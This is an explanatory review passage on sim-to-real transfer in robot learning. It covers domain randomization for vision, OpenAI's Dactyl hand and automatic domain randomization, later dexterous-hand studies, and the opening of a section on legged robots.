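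### The first flights and grasps

*CAD2RL* (Sadeghi and Levine, 2016) trained a drone to fly through hallways without using any real images. The network divided each colour image from the drone's camera into a 41 by 41 grid and estimated, for each cell, how well the drone would stay clear of obstacles if it flew in that direction. The drone then flew toward the best cell. It was trained in nine hand-modelled hallways with random textures, lights and furniture. From each sampled position, the program tried all 1,681 directions, which is easy in simulation because the drone can be put back after every attempt.

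In one building at Berkeley, the real drone flew 164 metres with six collisions, or one every 27 metres. In another, with narrower hallways, glossy walls and stronger air currents, it flew 55 metres with four collisions. A version that learned only to detect free space within a metre, without reinforcement learning, collided about twice as often. Both versions trained on randomized images, so this comparison measures the benefit of reinforcement learning, not randomization. In a separate flight, the drone crashed into a glass door that reflected the hallway, and the training scenes had contained nothing similar.

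To test randomization itself, Sadeghi and Levine trained networks to mark free space in an image and compared them on 620 real images, using a depth camera to determine the correct answers. The network trained on nine randomized hallways did better than networks trained with fixed textures and lighting on either the same nine hallways or three of them. It also did better than a network trained on a realistic 3D scan of a hallway in one of the test buildings. They concluded that diversity can matter more than realism. However, the scan covered only one hallway, so a varied set of realistic hallways might have done as well or better.

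Picking up objects requires more precision than following a hallway. Tobin and colleagues tested their detectors on 480 webcam images of eight shapes and found an average error of about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation. With two of the best detectors, a robot picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, some in heavy clutter. It also picked up a can of Spam from among unfamiliar groceries in 9 of 10 attempts.

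They then removed parts of the procedure one at a time. Training without distractors raised the error on cluttered real tables from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. Training with a fixed camera raised the error for an object alone on the table from 1.3 to 2.0 centimetres, and leaving out image noise made almost no difference. When they trained on 10,000 images, accuracy fell sharply if those images shared fewer than 1,000 sets of textures and lights. With 1,000 sets, 10,000 images did about as well as 1,000 fully randomized ones, so the 9,000 extra arrangements of the objects added little without new textures and lights.

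Tobin and colleagues found that, with enough simulated images, a network starting from random weights did nearly as well as one already trained on real photographs. They had expected to need that earlier training.

### Training with and without randomization

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) shows how much difference randomization can make. Three cameras filmed the cube, and a network estimated its position, orientation and face angles for a separate control policy. OpenAI trained the network only on rendered images. It compared its full training method with the same method without randomization and reported the best of three runs for each.

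| Average error | Randomized: simulation | Randomized: real | Not randomized: simulation | Not randomized: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 6.52° | 7.81° | 3.95° | 128.83° |
| Position | 2.63 mm | 6.47 mm | 2.97 mm | 69.40 mm |
| Angle of top face | 11.95° | 15.92° | 8.56° | 85.33° |

Two orientations picked at random differ by about 126.5 degrees on average, and two random face angles by 90. On real images, the network trained without randomization was therefore little more accurate than random guessing. Its position error was larger than the cube's width of about 57 millimetres.

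The scores in simulation didn't predict this. The unrandomized network actually scored better there on both angles, because it had the easier task of learning only one appearance. However, the experiment compared using all the variations with using none, so it doesn't show which ones the network needed.

### Translating every image into one style

Randomization worked less well when a single network had to learn both to interpret images and to choose actions. In *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim*, James, Wohlhart and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to train a robot arm to pick up unfamiliar objects from a tray, using images from a camera over its shoulder. They compared training on simulated images in one plain style, training with three levels of randomization, and their own method, which translates every image into the plain style.

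The translator learned from pairs of images, made by freezing the simulated scene at each time step and rendering it twice. One version had random textures and lighting. The other had a fixed light and uniform colours for the background, the tray and each segment of the arm, while the objects kept their random textures. The translator learned to turn the first image into the second, and also to predict the distance and category of each pixel. A second network learned to distinguish translated images from genuine plain ones, which made the translator's output sharper. The translator could then treat a photograph from the real camera as one more unfamiliar style to convert. The grasping policy received both the original and the translated image.

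| Training images | Success in simulation | Success on real robots | After 5,000 real practice grasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain style | 99% | 21% | 30% |
| Mild randomization | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Medium randomization | 98% | 35% | 77% |
| Heavy randomization | 98% | 33% | 85% |
| Heavy randomization, translated | 99% | 70% | 91% |

Every method was almost perfect in simulation, but ordinary randomization succeeded in only just over a third of real attempts, and stronger randomization didn't help. James and colleagues suggest that the translator does better because it handles the visual work, leaving the grasping network a simpler task. It also produces an image that engineers can inspect. But it introduced a new kind of failure by adding stray marks near the gripper. These looked like small objects, so the robot often failed to detect that it had missed and rarely tried again.

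The last column shows that heavy randomization also helped the policy learn from real practice, a benefit that did not appear in the first real test. After 5,000 real grasps, about a day's practice, the policy trained with heavy randomization rose from 33% to 85%, while the one trained on plain images reached only 30%. Randomization had apparently taught the network visual features that needed only a small correction. For comparison, a system trained on 580,000 real grasps scored 87%.

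### Which variations matter most

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran more than 10,000 trials on real robots for the largest recent comparison, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*. They studied vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce motor commands. Such models start from networks already trained on large collections of images and text. Jin and colleagues trained one to imitate 100 simulated demonstrations of each of five tasks, such as stacking two bowls or pressing a bell, using no real data. The table shows real-world success rates averaged over the five tasks.

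| What varied in training | Range | Redrawn once per episode | Redrawn every frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 7% | – |
| Distractors | 731 possible objects | 8% | – |
| Lighting | Colour, type, brightness, position | 13% | 14% |
| Background | 11,000 textures | 15% | 21% |
| Camera position | Up to 1 cm | 21% | 27% |
| Table height | Up to 3 cm up or down | 27% | – |
| All five | As above | 38% | – |

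Jin and colleagues found that tiny changes in geometry helped more than thousands of textures, and they conclude that spatial variation drives transfer while varying appearance adds to it. This is somewhat surprising because the real tests changed the tablecloth, lighting, objects and distractors, but not the height of the table or the position of the camera. A likely explanation is that a policy trained with a fixed camera and table can associate each place in the image with one arm movement, and then misses if the real camera is a centimetre away from its simulated position. If so, the ranking of spatial variation above appearance partly reflects how accurately this laboratory had measured its set-up, and could differ elsewhere.

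Redrawing the scene at every frame also helped, although the usual practice is to draw it once per episode. The table height and the distractors stayed fixed within each episode, since moving them would have disrupted the task. Jin and colleagues argue that continuous change stops the policy from depending on a static scene. A simpler possibility is that the policy benefits from seeing more backgrounds. With 100 demonstrations, drawing once per episode provides only 100 backgrounds per task, well below the 1,000 that Tobin's detector needed. Drawing at every frame provides roughly 8,500 to 31,000, depending on the length of the task. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

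The training method mattered as much as the images. A version of the model that produced commands in a different format succeeded only 5.6% of the time after imitation learning without randomization. Adding reinforcement learning in the same unvaried simulator raised this to 33.4%, and adding it in a randomized simulator raised it to 42.8%. Even the best policies remained unreliable, and no policy succeeded at striking a block with a hammer more than 16.2% of the time.

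### Realism and randomness together

Jin and colleagues also varied the quality of the rendering while keeping all five kinds of randomization. Average real-world success was 15% with a basic renderer, 30% with ray tracing, which follows the paths of light through the scene, and 38% with more detailed ray tracing. They call the last improvement marginal, but it raised success at placing a cup on a coaster from 23% to 41%. In this study, realistic images still helped even with randomization. Distorting the physics reduced success less than basic rendering did. With almost no friction and gravity at about half a percent of its true strength, the average fell only to 30%.

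These results seem to conflict with those of Sadeghi and Levine, whose crude images worked better than a realistic scan. The experiments differ in too many ways to resolve the conflict, including the number of training images and the use of a model already trained on photographs. But images can be both realistic and varied, and recent systems try to achieve both.

Some methods build the simulated scene from photographs. 3D Gaussian splatting represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs, fitted to photographs so that a computer can draw the scene from new viewpoints. *D-REX* (2026) makes two such models from phone videos, one to produce realistic images and the other to give the simulator solid shapes for detecting collisions. *DEXTERA* (2026) builds its simulated scene from a single image.

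A reconstruction captures only one place under one set of lights. *ViserDex* (Bhardwaj, Wilder-Smith and colleagues, 2026) therefore randomizes the blobs in physically consistent ways before drawing each image, which adds variety while keeping the images photorealistic. The resulting policy lets a robot hand turn objects between its fingers using one ordinary colour camera, whereas earlier systems needed several cameras or computationally heavy ray tracing. It was demonstrated on a real hand with complex-shaped objects and under different lighting.

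Generative restyling uses a neural network to redraw simulated frames in the style of real photographs. This is the reverse of what James and colleagues did, and it usually requires photographs from the place where the robot will work. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an unconstrained network may also change the shape of a lane, the edge of a road or the position of an obstacle. The image then no longer matches the simulated world in which the policy acts, so training rewards the wrong response to the image.

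Yao and colleagues avoid this in their own method for small driving robots. They treat each image as a sum of wave patterns and randomize the strength of the waves, which mostly determines texture, colour and lighting. They leave the alignment of the waves unchanged because it mostly determines where the edges are. They also measure which parts of the image influenced the wheel commands of an earlier policy, and disturb those parts less. In real tests, the new policy drove further than one trained with ordinary randomization, especially against cluttered backgrounds. If the earlier policy relied on something irrelevant, the method would protect that too. Yao and colleagues reduce this risk by using an earlier policy that was itself trained with randomization.

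A depth camera avoids part of the problem because it measures distance rather than colour or printed patterns. James and colleagues acknowledged its appeal but noted that it does not suit every situation and that colour cameras are cheap. *DextrAH-RGB* (2024) later showed that a robot hand could grasp unfamiliar objects using colour images alone, with results competitive with depth-based policies.

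A policy can even be trained without images. In *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) use existing software to estimate an object's position and orientation from colour and depth images, and randomize the software's errors in training. The training estimates are typically off by 10 millimetres along each axis and 5 degrees in orientation, arrive up to 150 milliseconds late, and fail to update 3% of the time. The real hand moved an object to three successive targets in 80% of attempts. Without a reward for keeping a secure grip, the rate was 20%. The method needs an accurate 3D model of each object in advance.

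### A humanoid with a colour camera

*VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025) applied visual randomization to a walking humanoid, the Unitree G1. The robot walks between two tables, puts down one object, picks up another, turns around and starts again. Training had two stages because rendering images makes simulation at least ten times slower. First, a teacher policy learned the task without images, from exact positions supplied by the simulator. Then a student policy learned to imitate the teacher using only colour images and readings from the robot's own body. The second stage ran on 64 graphics processors, and training with far fewer often failed.

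They randomized lighting, materials and colours, image quality, camera position and the delay before each image arrives. The camera sits at a slightly different angle on each G1 and can shift over time, so they adjusted the simulated camera until its view matched the real one, then varied it around that setting. Jin and colleagues' results also suggest that the camera's position is important, since varying it by up to a centimetre in training helped more than varying textures or lighting.

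With no training on the real robot, the G1's policy succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive trials (92%), taking 20.2 seconds per cycle. Remotely controlling the same robot, a human operator with more than 1,000 hours of experience succeeded every time but took 21.4 seconds, while an operator with about an hour's practice succeeded in 73% of attempts. Xue and colleagues also changed the lighting, the tablecloth, the height and type of table, the starting positions and the kind of object, and report that the robot consistently completed the task. The policy's 92% success rate is far above the 38% that Jin and colleagues reached with all five variations, but it had much more simulated practice and only one routine to learn.

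## What did randomized physics achieve with a robot hand?

To turn a block between its fingers, a robot hand has to repeatedly grip, slide and release it, and simulators model this kind of contact badly. OpenAI worked on this problem in its Dactyl programme, using a plain block in 2018 and a Rubik's Cube in 2019. It trained both policies entirely in simulation, with heavily randomized physics.

### Turning a block in the palm

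In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand whose 20 motors move 24 joints by pulling on tendons. In each trial, someone placed a block on the palm, and the policy had to turn it to within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of a random target orientation. After each success, a new target appeared. The trial ended when the block fell, when the policy had spent 80 seconds on one target, or when it had reached 50 targets.

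Every 80 milliseconds, the policy received the positions of the five fingertips, the position of the block and the rotation still needed to reach the target, then chose a small change in angle for each motor. A motion-capture system supplied the measurements, although in some trials a separate network estimated the block's position and orientation from three ordinary cameras. Andrychowicz and colleagues did not use the hand's touch sensors because the readings depend on air pressure and temperature as well as on contact, which makes them hard to simulate. The policy received reward for bringing the block closer to the target, plus 5 points for reaching it, and lost 20 points for dropping the block.

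The simulated hand differed from the real one in known ways. Forces acted directly on its joints instead of through tendons, and its fingertips did not deform. The team measured what it could on the real hand, then drew new values around those measurements at the start of every episode:

| Property | Random variation |
|---|---|
| Size of the block | 95% to 105% of the standard value |
| Mass of the block and of each part of the hand | 50% to 150% |
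| Surface friction | 70% to 130% |
| Damping in the joints | 30% to 300% |
| Strength of the motors' response | 75% to 150% |
| Limits of each joint's movement | Shifted, typically by 0.15 radians (9 degrees) |
| Gravity, in each direction | Shifted, typically by 0.4 m/s² |

They also added effects that the simulator lacked. In each episode, each motor had a 50% chance of reacting 80 milliseconds late throughout. The joints had some slack, motion-capture markers vanished for a second at a time, and small random forces pushed the block. They added noise to the observations too. Some of it changed at every step, and some stayed the same for a whole episode, like the error from a marker placed slightly off-centre.

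The policy was an LSTM, a network with memory, like the one used for the hockey puck. During training, a second network, which estimated future reward, also received exact values that the real hand can't sense, a technique also used to train walking robots. About 6,000 processor cores and eight graphics processors generated two years of simulated experience per hour. Without randomization, the policy learned the task in about 3 simulated years, or an hour and a half of real time. With everything randomized, it took about 100 simulated years, or 50 hours, to reach the same score. Randomization thus slowed training more than thirtyfold, compared with about threefold for the puck.

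### What the randomization contributed

Andrychowicz and colleagues trained five policies that differed in which parts of the randomization were left out, and ran each one ten times on the real hand. They alternated between the policies so that any change in the hand would affect all five alike. For each of the other policies, the last column pairs every one of its trials with every trial of the fully randomized policy and gives the share of pairs in which the fully randomized policy reached more targets, counting ties as half.

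| Training | Median targets in a row | Mean | Full randomization does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| All randomizations | 13 | 18.8 | – |
| No observation noise | 8.5 | 15.1 | 54% |
| No physics randomization | 2 | 3.5 | 82% |
| No added effects (delay, slack and so on) | 2 | 3.5 | 85% |
| No randomization | 0 | 1.1 | 94% |

The best policy's results ranged from 1 to 50 targets, so ten trials can show only large differences. Randomization as a whole clearly helped. The benefit of observation noise is too small to distinguish from chance, at least with motion capture, which measures positions very precisely. But when the cameras tracked the block, leaving out the noise lowered the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

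The added effects mattered about as much as the physics randomization. But delays and slack also make the simulated hand a more accurate copy of the real one, so some of the improvement may come from better modelling rather than from variation. The experiment can't separate the two.

Even the best policy reached a median of 50 targets in simulation but only 13 on the robot. The hand most often dropped the block while tilting its wrist downward. When the team locked that joint and trained the policy further, the median on the robot rose to 28.5. Locking the joint appears to have helped a good deal, although these trials took place at a different time from the earlier ones.

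The hand did worse with other objects. It managed a median of 5 rotations in a row with an octagonal prism, and never more than a few in a brief experiment with a sphere. Andrychowicz and colleagues had chosen the randomizations for a block, which hardly rolls. They suggest that they hadn't randomized the parameters that govern rolling, or that a rolling object reacts more strongly to details that the simulated hand lacked, such as screw holes.

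They also tested whether the policy needed its memory. A feed-forward policy, which has no memory, reached a median of 3.5 targets on the real hand, compared with 13 for the LSTM, and often got stuck until time ran out. In simulation without randomization, both kinds of policy learned equally fast and equally well. Memory helped only when the physics varied, which fits the theory that a policy has to work out which of many possible environments it is in. The real-hand comparison is weaker evidence than the table above because the trials took place at different times, and the hand broke often and changed with each repair.

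### Automatic domain randomization

Setting the ranges took months of adjusting the simulator and testing on the robot. Over the next year or so, OpenAI extended the rubber on the hand's fingertips, enlarged a pulley in the wrist and upgraded the parts that keep the tendons tight. When the team then ran the 2018 policy on the modified hand, the median fell from 13 targets to 2. The ranges had apparently suited the hand as it was in 2018, and these modest upgrades changed it more than the policy could handle.

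*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* introduced automatic domain randomization (ADR) to replace the manual tuning. Training starts in a single simulated world, and ADR widens the range of each parameter for as long as the policy copes. It works as follows:

1. Set both ends of every parameter's range to the same value, measured on the real hand where possible.
2. Draw a world at random from the current ranges.
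3. Pick one parameter and one end of its range at random, and set the parameter to exactly that end. OpenAI calls this boundary sampling.
4. Run the policy for one episode in this world, and add its number of successes to a list (the performance buffer) kept for that end.
5. When the list holds 240 results, take their average and empty the list.
6. If the average is 20 successes or more, move that end outward by 0.02. If it is 10 or fewer, move it inward by 0.02. Otherwise leave it alone.

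Half of all episodes follow this procedure. In the other half, ADR samples every parameter from its current range and leaves the ranges unchanged. The policy learns from both kinds of episode.

The step of 0.02 is not in millimetres or kilograms. ADR adjusts a number λ for each property, and a formula converts λ into a physical value. For the size of the cube, the formula is

$$\text{width}=57\ \text{mm}\times e^{0.15\lambda},$$

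taking 57 millimetres as the standard width. Suppose λ currently ranges from −0.40 to 0.60, so simulated cubes are between 53.7 and 62.4 millimetres wide. ADR has now run 240 episodes with λ at exactly 0.60, and the policy averaged 22 successes. That is above 20, so the upper end moves to 0.62, and the largest cube grows to 62.6 millimetres. With an average of 14, the range would have stayed the same. With an average of 9, the upper end would have dropped to 0.58. (OpenAI's published pseudocode adds 0.02 after a good result at either end, but at the lower end the value has to go down for the range to widen.)

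ADR widens its ranges slowly by design. With 50 parameters, the ranges have 100 ends, and moving each end once takes 24,000 test episodes. Each test also pushes only one parameter to its limit while the others take ordinary values, so ADR can widen every range without checking how the policy performs when several parameters are extreme at once.

OpenAI measures how wide the ranges have become with a quantity called ADR entropy. For d parameters with lower ends $\phi_i^L$ and upper ends $\phi_i^H$, it is

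$$\mathcal H=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\big(\phi_i^H-\phi_i^L\big),$$

in units of nats per dimension (a nat is the unit of information that goes with the natural logarithm). In the example, the cube's range had a width of 1. If the only other parameter has a range of width 0.5, then

$$\mathcal H=\tfrac12\,(\ln 1+\ln 0.5)\approx-0.35.$$

Widening the cube's range to 1.02 raises the measure to −0.34. A negative value means that the typical width is below 1. The measure weights every parameter equally, so a wide range for a parameter that hardly affects the task counts as much as a wide range for friction.

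By the end of training, the ranges were far wider than those people had chosen in 2018. Block width varied from 46 to 64 millimetres, about 16% either way, up from 5%, and gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s².

ADR can vary only the effects that the simulator already models. To imitate effects that it lacks, OpenAI mixed the policy's commands with those of a second network, whose weights were drawn at random at the start of each episode and never trained. This network also applied random forces and torques to the cube. Researchers had earlier trained such networks to be as disruptive as possible, but in OpenAI's simulated tests, the untrained networks prepared the policy better for unfamiliar environments. OpenAI suggests that trained networks disrupt the policy more strongly but in less varied ways.

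### Wider ranges and better transfer

OpenAI tested ADR on the block task, again with ten trials per policy. The small, medium and large policies are snapshots of a single training run. The XL and XXL policies come from two much longer runs that used more computing power.

| Policy | Training | ADR entropy | Median in simulation | Median on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, results from 2018 | – | – | 50 | 13 |
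| 2018 policy, run again in 2019 | – | – | 50 | 2 |
| Manual ranges, new policy | 13.8 days | −0.348 | 50 | 1 |
| ADR small | 0.6 days | −0.881 | 15 | 0.5 |
| ADR medium | 4.4 days | −0.135 | 50 | 2 |
| ADR large | 13.8 days | 0.126 | 50 | 11.5 |
| ADR XL | Longer, more computing power | 0.305 | 50 | 12.5 |
| ADR XXL | Longer, more computing power | 0.393 | 50 | 42 |

(For the manual ranges, OpenAI ran ADR on the finished policy without training it further and recorded the entropy once the ranges stopped changing. It treats this figure as an upper limit.)

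The real-hand median rises with entropy from 0.5 to 42, while the simulated median is 50 for almost every policy and so doesn't predict performance on the real hand. But the large policy had also trained more than twenty times as long as the small one, and the two longest runs had more computing power and several changes to the network and settings during training. The table can't show how much of the improvement came from wider ranges and how much from longer training.

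The fairest comparison is between the large ADR policy and the one with manual ranges, which had the same training time, network and settings. The ADR policy scored 11.5 and the manual one scored 1. However, OpenAI had not adjusted the manual ranges to the upgraded hand. The result therefore shows that ADR beats outdated manual ranges and saves the work of updating them, but not that it beats carefully tuned ranges, with which the 2018 policy had reached a median of 13.

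The median of 42 is also sensitive to the result of a single trial. In the XXL policy's ten trials, the hand reached 50 targets four times and 43, 41, 13, 12, 6 and 5 targets in the other trials. If one of the six long trials had ended early, the median would have been about 27, which would still be the best in the table.

OpenAI also tested whether it matters that the ranges grow gradually. It took the ranges that ADR had reached at four points and trained new policies from scratch with each set held fixed. Policies learned much faster with ADR than with any of the fixed sets, and the wider the fixed ranges were, the longer training took. OpenAI suspects that with wide enough ranges and a hard enough task, an untrained policy would earn too little reward to learn anything. OpenAI made this comparison only in simulation, so it is evidence that gradual widening speeds up training, but not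 that it produces a better policy on a real hand.

ADR made less difference for images. On photographs of the real cube, the network that estimated its orientation was off by an average of 7.5 degrees with ADR and 7.8 degrees with manually set ranges. Training without any visual randomization led to much larger errors.

A more accurate simulator also helped. Before the final experiments, OpenAI remodelled how the finger joints move together and fitted the simulated joints to recordings of the real ones. On a simplified cube with only two moving faces, a policy trained in the old simulator averaged 4.8 face rotations on the real hand, and one trained in the new simulator averaged 14.3. ADR randomized the hand's physics starting from a model based on careful measurements.

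### The Rubik's Cube

A Rubik's Cube is much harder to handle than a block because its faces turn, jam and snap into place. OpenAI simulated the cube as 26 separate pieces, calibrated them only roughly, and relied on ADR to cover the differences from the real cube. The hand could either flip the cube to bring another face to the top or turn the top face by 90 degrees. Training took several months on 64 graphics processors and about 29,000 processor cores, and used roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

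The hand had to start with a solved cube and scramble it by following a fixed sequence of 43 moves (26 face turns and 17 flips). Scrambling a cube is about as hard for the hand as unscrambling it, so OpenAI counts a complete sequence as equivalent to solving a fully scrambled cube, and the first 22 moves as half a scramble. The test was demanding because very few positions of the cube need as many as 26 quarter turns to solve.

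| Policy | Source of the face angles | Median moves | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges, 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR XL, months | Sensors in the cube | 12.5 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR XXL, months | Sensors in the cube | 22 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR XXL, months | Cameras | 10.5 | 20% | 0% |

After two weeks of training each, the policy trained with ADR was hardly better than the one trained with manual ranges. The large improvement came with months of further training. The XL and XXL policies had almost the same entropy (0.467 and 0.479) but medians of 12.5 and 22, so something other than the width of the ranges must explain the difference, such as longer training, changes to the network or luck.

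Each percentage again comes from ten trials. The best policy completed the full scramble twice and fell one move short in another trial. Two successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 3% and 56%. The 60% for half scrambles includes two trials that stopped at exactly 22 moves, the minimum for success.

Performance also depended on the sensors. In most trials, cameras tracked the cube's position and orientation, while a modified commercial "smart cube" measured its own face angles and sent them by Bluetooth. OpenAI had planned the smart cube as a temporary measure while it worked on the vision network. When the face angles came from cameras alone, the hand never finished a full scramble. That setup also required a corner cut out of each centre sticker, so that the network could tell which way a face was turned, and motion capture to track the fingertips.

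The word "solving" in the title led to a public dispute. Critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, objected that the neural network had not worked out how to solve the cube. A standard program, the Kociemba solver, calculated the moves, and the policy carried them out. OpenAI explains this in the paper and describes the problem as one of sensing and control, but the title alone could easily mislead readers. The hand's achievement was physical, and it was impressive for a general-purpose hand because earlier robots that solved the cube were built only for that task.

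OpenAI also tested the hand under disturbances that had not appeared in training. It put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket, and prodded the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still managed several moves under each condition, but OpenAI didn't measure success rates for these tests, so we don't know how often the policy would succeed.

### Does the policy adapt while it works?

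OpenAI argues that these policies learn about the cube and the hand as they handle them, which it calls emergent meta-learning. This adaptation at test time would have to happen in the LSTM's memory, because the network's weights stay fixed. Nobody trained the memory to store physical properties.

The main evidence comes from 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand flipped the cube up to 50 times. The first flip took between five and six seconds on average, and later ones about four. The hand also dropped the cube most often at the beginning. OpenAI timed only the trials that reached 50 flips. Trials in difficult worlds tend to end early, so including them would have improved the average for later flips even without any learning.

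It then interfered after the 10th and 30th flips in three different ways:

| Interference | Flip time | Drops |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the policy's memory | Rises at once, then falls again | Almost none |
| Draw new physics, keep the memory | Rises at once, then falls again | More than after erasing the memory |
| Disable a random joint | Rises, then falls | Jump, then gradually become rarer |

Erasing the memory slowed the hand even though the physics stayed the same and the cube was already in a good position, so an awkward start doesn't fully explain the slow first flip. But the memory may include more than knowledge of the physics, such as how fast the cube is moving or which finger is about to let go, and losing that information would briefly slow any policy.

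The experiment with new physics avoids this problem because the memory stays intact and only its information about the world becomes wrong. The hand did worse at first and recovered over the following flips, as one would expect if it had been relying on what it had learned. This gradual recovery is the strongest evidence for adaptation, because a sudden change in friction or gravity could upset the grip of a policy that doesn't adapt, but such a policy would have no obvious reason to improve over many flips.

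When a joint was disabled partway through, the hand never quite performed as well as one whose joint had been disabled from the start. OpenAI suggests that the policy's memory was already partly set for a fully working hand, or that the policy had less time to adapt to the disabled joint. Neither hand did as well as one with all its joints working.

OpenAI also tested whether the LSTM's memory contained information about physical properties. It trained a small network, called a probe, to judge from the LSTM's internal state whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. At the start of an episode, the probe did little better than guessing. Within a few seconds it was right more than 80% of the time, similar to what Andrychowicz and colleagues had found with the block. Accuracy for the Rubik's Cube's mass reached only 50% to 60%, probably because the policy turned the cube slowly and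 carefully, so the weight hardly mattered. The policy for the block tossed it around more, and its memory contained more information about mass.

The probe's accuracy was higher for policies with wider training ranges, from 68% for the small ADR policy to 83% for the XL policy. The policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer, so this comparison, like the transfer results, can't separate the effects of range and training time.

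A probe can show that information is present in the memory, but not that the policy uses it. The policy constantly receives the positions of the fingertips and the cube, and the fingertips are further apart when they grip a larger cube, so the size might be readable from the latest observations alone. Training the same probe on those observations would have tested this. A stronger test would be to change the size stored in the memory and check whether the grip changes with it.

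All of this evidence comes from simulation. On the real hand, OpenAI noticed that the policy seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, and again after it had been stuck on one face for a while, as if its memory had lost information about how the cube moves. But OpenAI didn't count these cases. The only measurement on the real hand is the 2018 comparison, in which the policy with memory reached a median of 13 targets and the policy without memory 3.5. Together, the experiments make it likely that the policies adapt. It remains unknown how much of their success on the real hand comes from adapting and how much from movements that work in almost any physical conditions.

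### Robot hands after the cube

In 2022, Handa and colleagues' DeXtreme project moved the cube-turning task to the Allegro Hand, a four-fingered robot hand. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Reality Gap*, attribute DeXtreme's robust results to a more accurate simulation combined with extensive randomization. OpenAI's work on the finger joints also combined a better simulator with more varied training.

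Liu, Wang and Yi took a different approach in 2025 with DexNDM, a method for rotating objects in the hand. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* (Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025), it uses recordings of the real hand to build a residual model that compensates for the difference between simulation and reality. This correction can deal with the errors that actually occur, while plain randomization has to prepare the policy for many possible hands.

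Dong and colleagues at ByteDance added the sense of touch that OpenAI had left out. Their five-fingered hand has 120 pressure sensors in each fingertip. Simulating soft rubber in detail would have been too slow for reinforcement learning, so their simulator only checks whether each sensor has sunk below the object's surface and takes the force to be proportional to that depth. For each finger, the policy receives the total force and the point where it is centred.

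The hand can't measure the torque in its joints, only the electric current in its motors. To link the two, the team pressed on the fingertips with different forces and found that force rose in proportion to current on the real hand and in proportion to torque in simulation. It scaled both quantities from 0 to 1, so the policy could use the real current in place of the simulated torque. It also modelled the way a motor weakens as it speeds up:

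$$\tau_{\max}=\tau_0\left(1-\frac{|\dot q|}{\dot q_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $\tau_0$ is the torque the motor can produce at a standstill, $\dot q$ is its current speed, and $\dot q_{\max}$ is the speed at which it can produce no torque. At the start of each episode, every motor received new random values for these limits, its efficiency and the slack in its gears.

In ten trials, the real hand turned a cube by 90 degrees a median of 22 times in a row. Without touch sensing, the median fell to 1. It fell to 2.5 when the team described the cube's orientation with quaternions, in which two different sets of four numbers represent the same orientation. Without the sensor inside the cube that measured its orientation, the median was 11.5.

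These figures are not comparable with OpenAI's because this hand turned the cube about only one axis. Dong and colleagues credit much of the robustness to their randomized motors, but they never trained a policy without the randomization, so the experiment shows that touch helps but doesn't test whether randomization does. *Closing the Reality Gap*, a shorter version of the work by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), contains the same trials, so it doesn't count as a second confirmation.

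Direct transfer fails on some tasks. Hsieh and colleagues wanted a robot hand to tighten screws with a screwdriver, but screw threads are difficult and slow to simulate. In simulation, they replaced the screwdriver with a simple handle on a hinge, randomized its mass, size and friction, and trained a policy to turn it. On the real robot, this policy completed 41.6% of the required turns on average and never finished the task in ten attempts.

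The simulated skill was still good enough to help collect real data. A person steered the robot's wrist with a joystick and switched the skill on whenever the fingers needed to turn the screwdriver. The team then trained a new policy to imitate 72 of these demonstrations, each two to three minutes long. The new policy completed 95% of the turns when its inputs included touch and a short history of observations, and 69% with neither. The same method tightened nuts of four shapes, including two that were not in the demonstrations, and completed at least 95% of the turns for each. The finger movements, which are hard for a person to control remotely, come from simulation, while the demonstrations on the real robot provide data on the contact that the simulator gets wrong.

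Lin and colleagues, whose hand moves objects to a chosen position as well as orientation, still rely on direct transfer. They vary friction more widely than OpenAI did in 2018, from half to twice its standard value, but vary the object's size less, by 2.5% either way. Much of the progress in simulation came from varying other things, such as the starting grasp. In one comparison, they trained one policy from many different grasps and another from small variations of a single grasp, using 6,842 starting positions for each. Training from varied grasps raised the success rate on unfamiliar grasps from 40.1% to 51.5%, and from 33.8% to 72.9% when the object had fallen onto the palm and the hand had to pick it up again.

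They also made the targets harder in steps, much as ADR widens its ranges. Training began with rotations of up to 5 degrees and movements of up to 10 millimetres, and a limit increased whenever the policy succeeded in 40% of attempts near it. Across the full range of targets, up to 180 degrees and 30 millimetres, this policy succeeded 59.5% of the time in simulation, compared with 6.2% for a policy trained on the full range from the start.

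## How do walking robots cope with ground they cannot measure?

A walking robot may meet different ground with every step. Friction drops when it moves from gravel to wet leaves, a box strapped to its back changes its balance, and snow gives way under a foot. The best way of walking changes too. In *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026) taught four-legged robots 11 gaits and found that each was best for at least one combination of terrain, speed and performance measure.

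The robot can't measure most of these conditions directly. It senses its own body through proprioception, using joint sensors and an inertial unit that detects rotation and acceleration. Cameras and laser scanners show the shape of the ground ahead, but not whether it is slippery or soft. Random variation in the ground is also hard to simulate, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators usually ignore it or treat it as simple bell-curve noise. But the exact friction and terrain are available in simulation, and the most successful walking policies of recent years used that information during training.

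### A learned model of the motors

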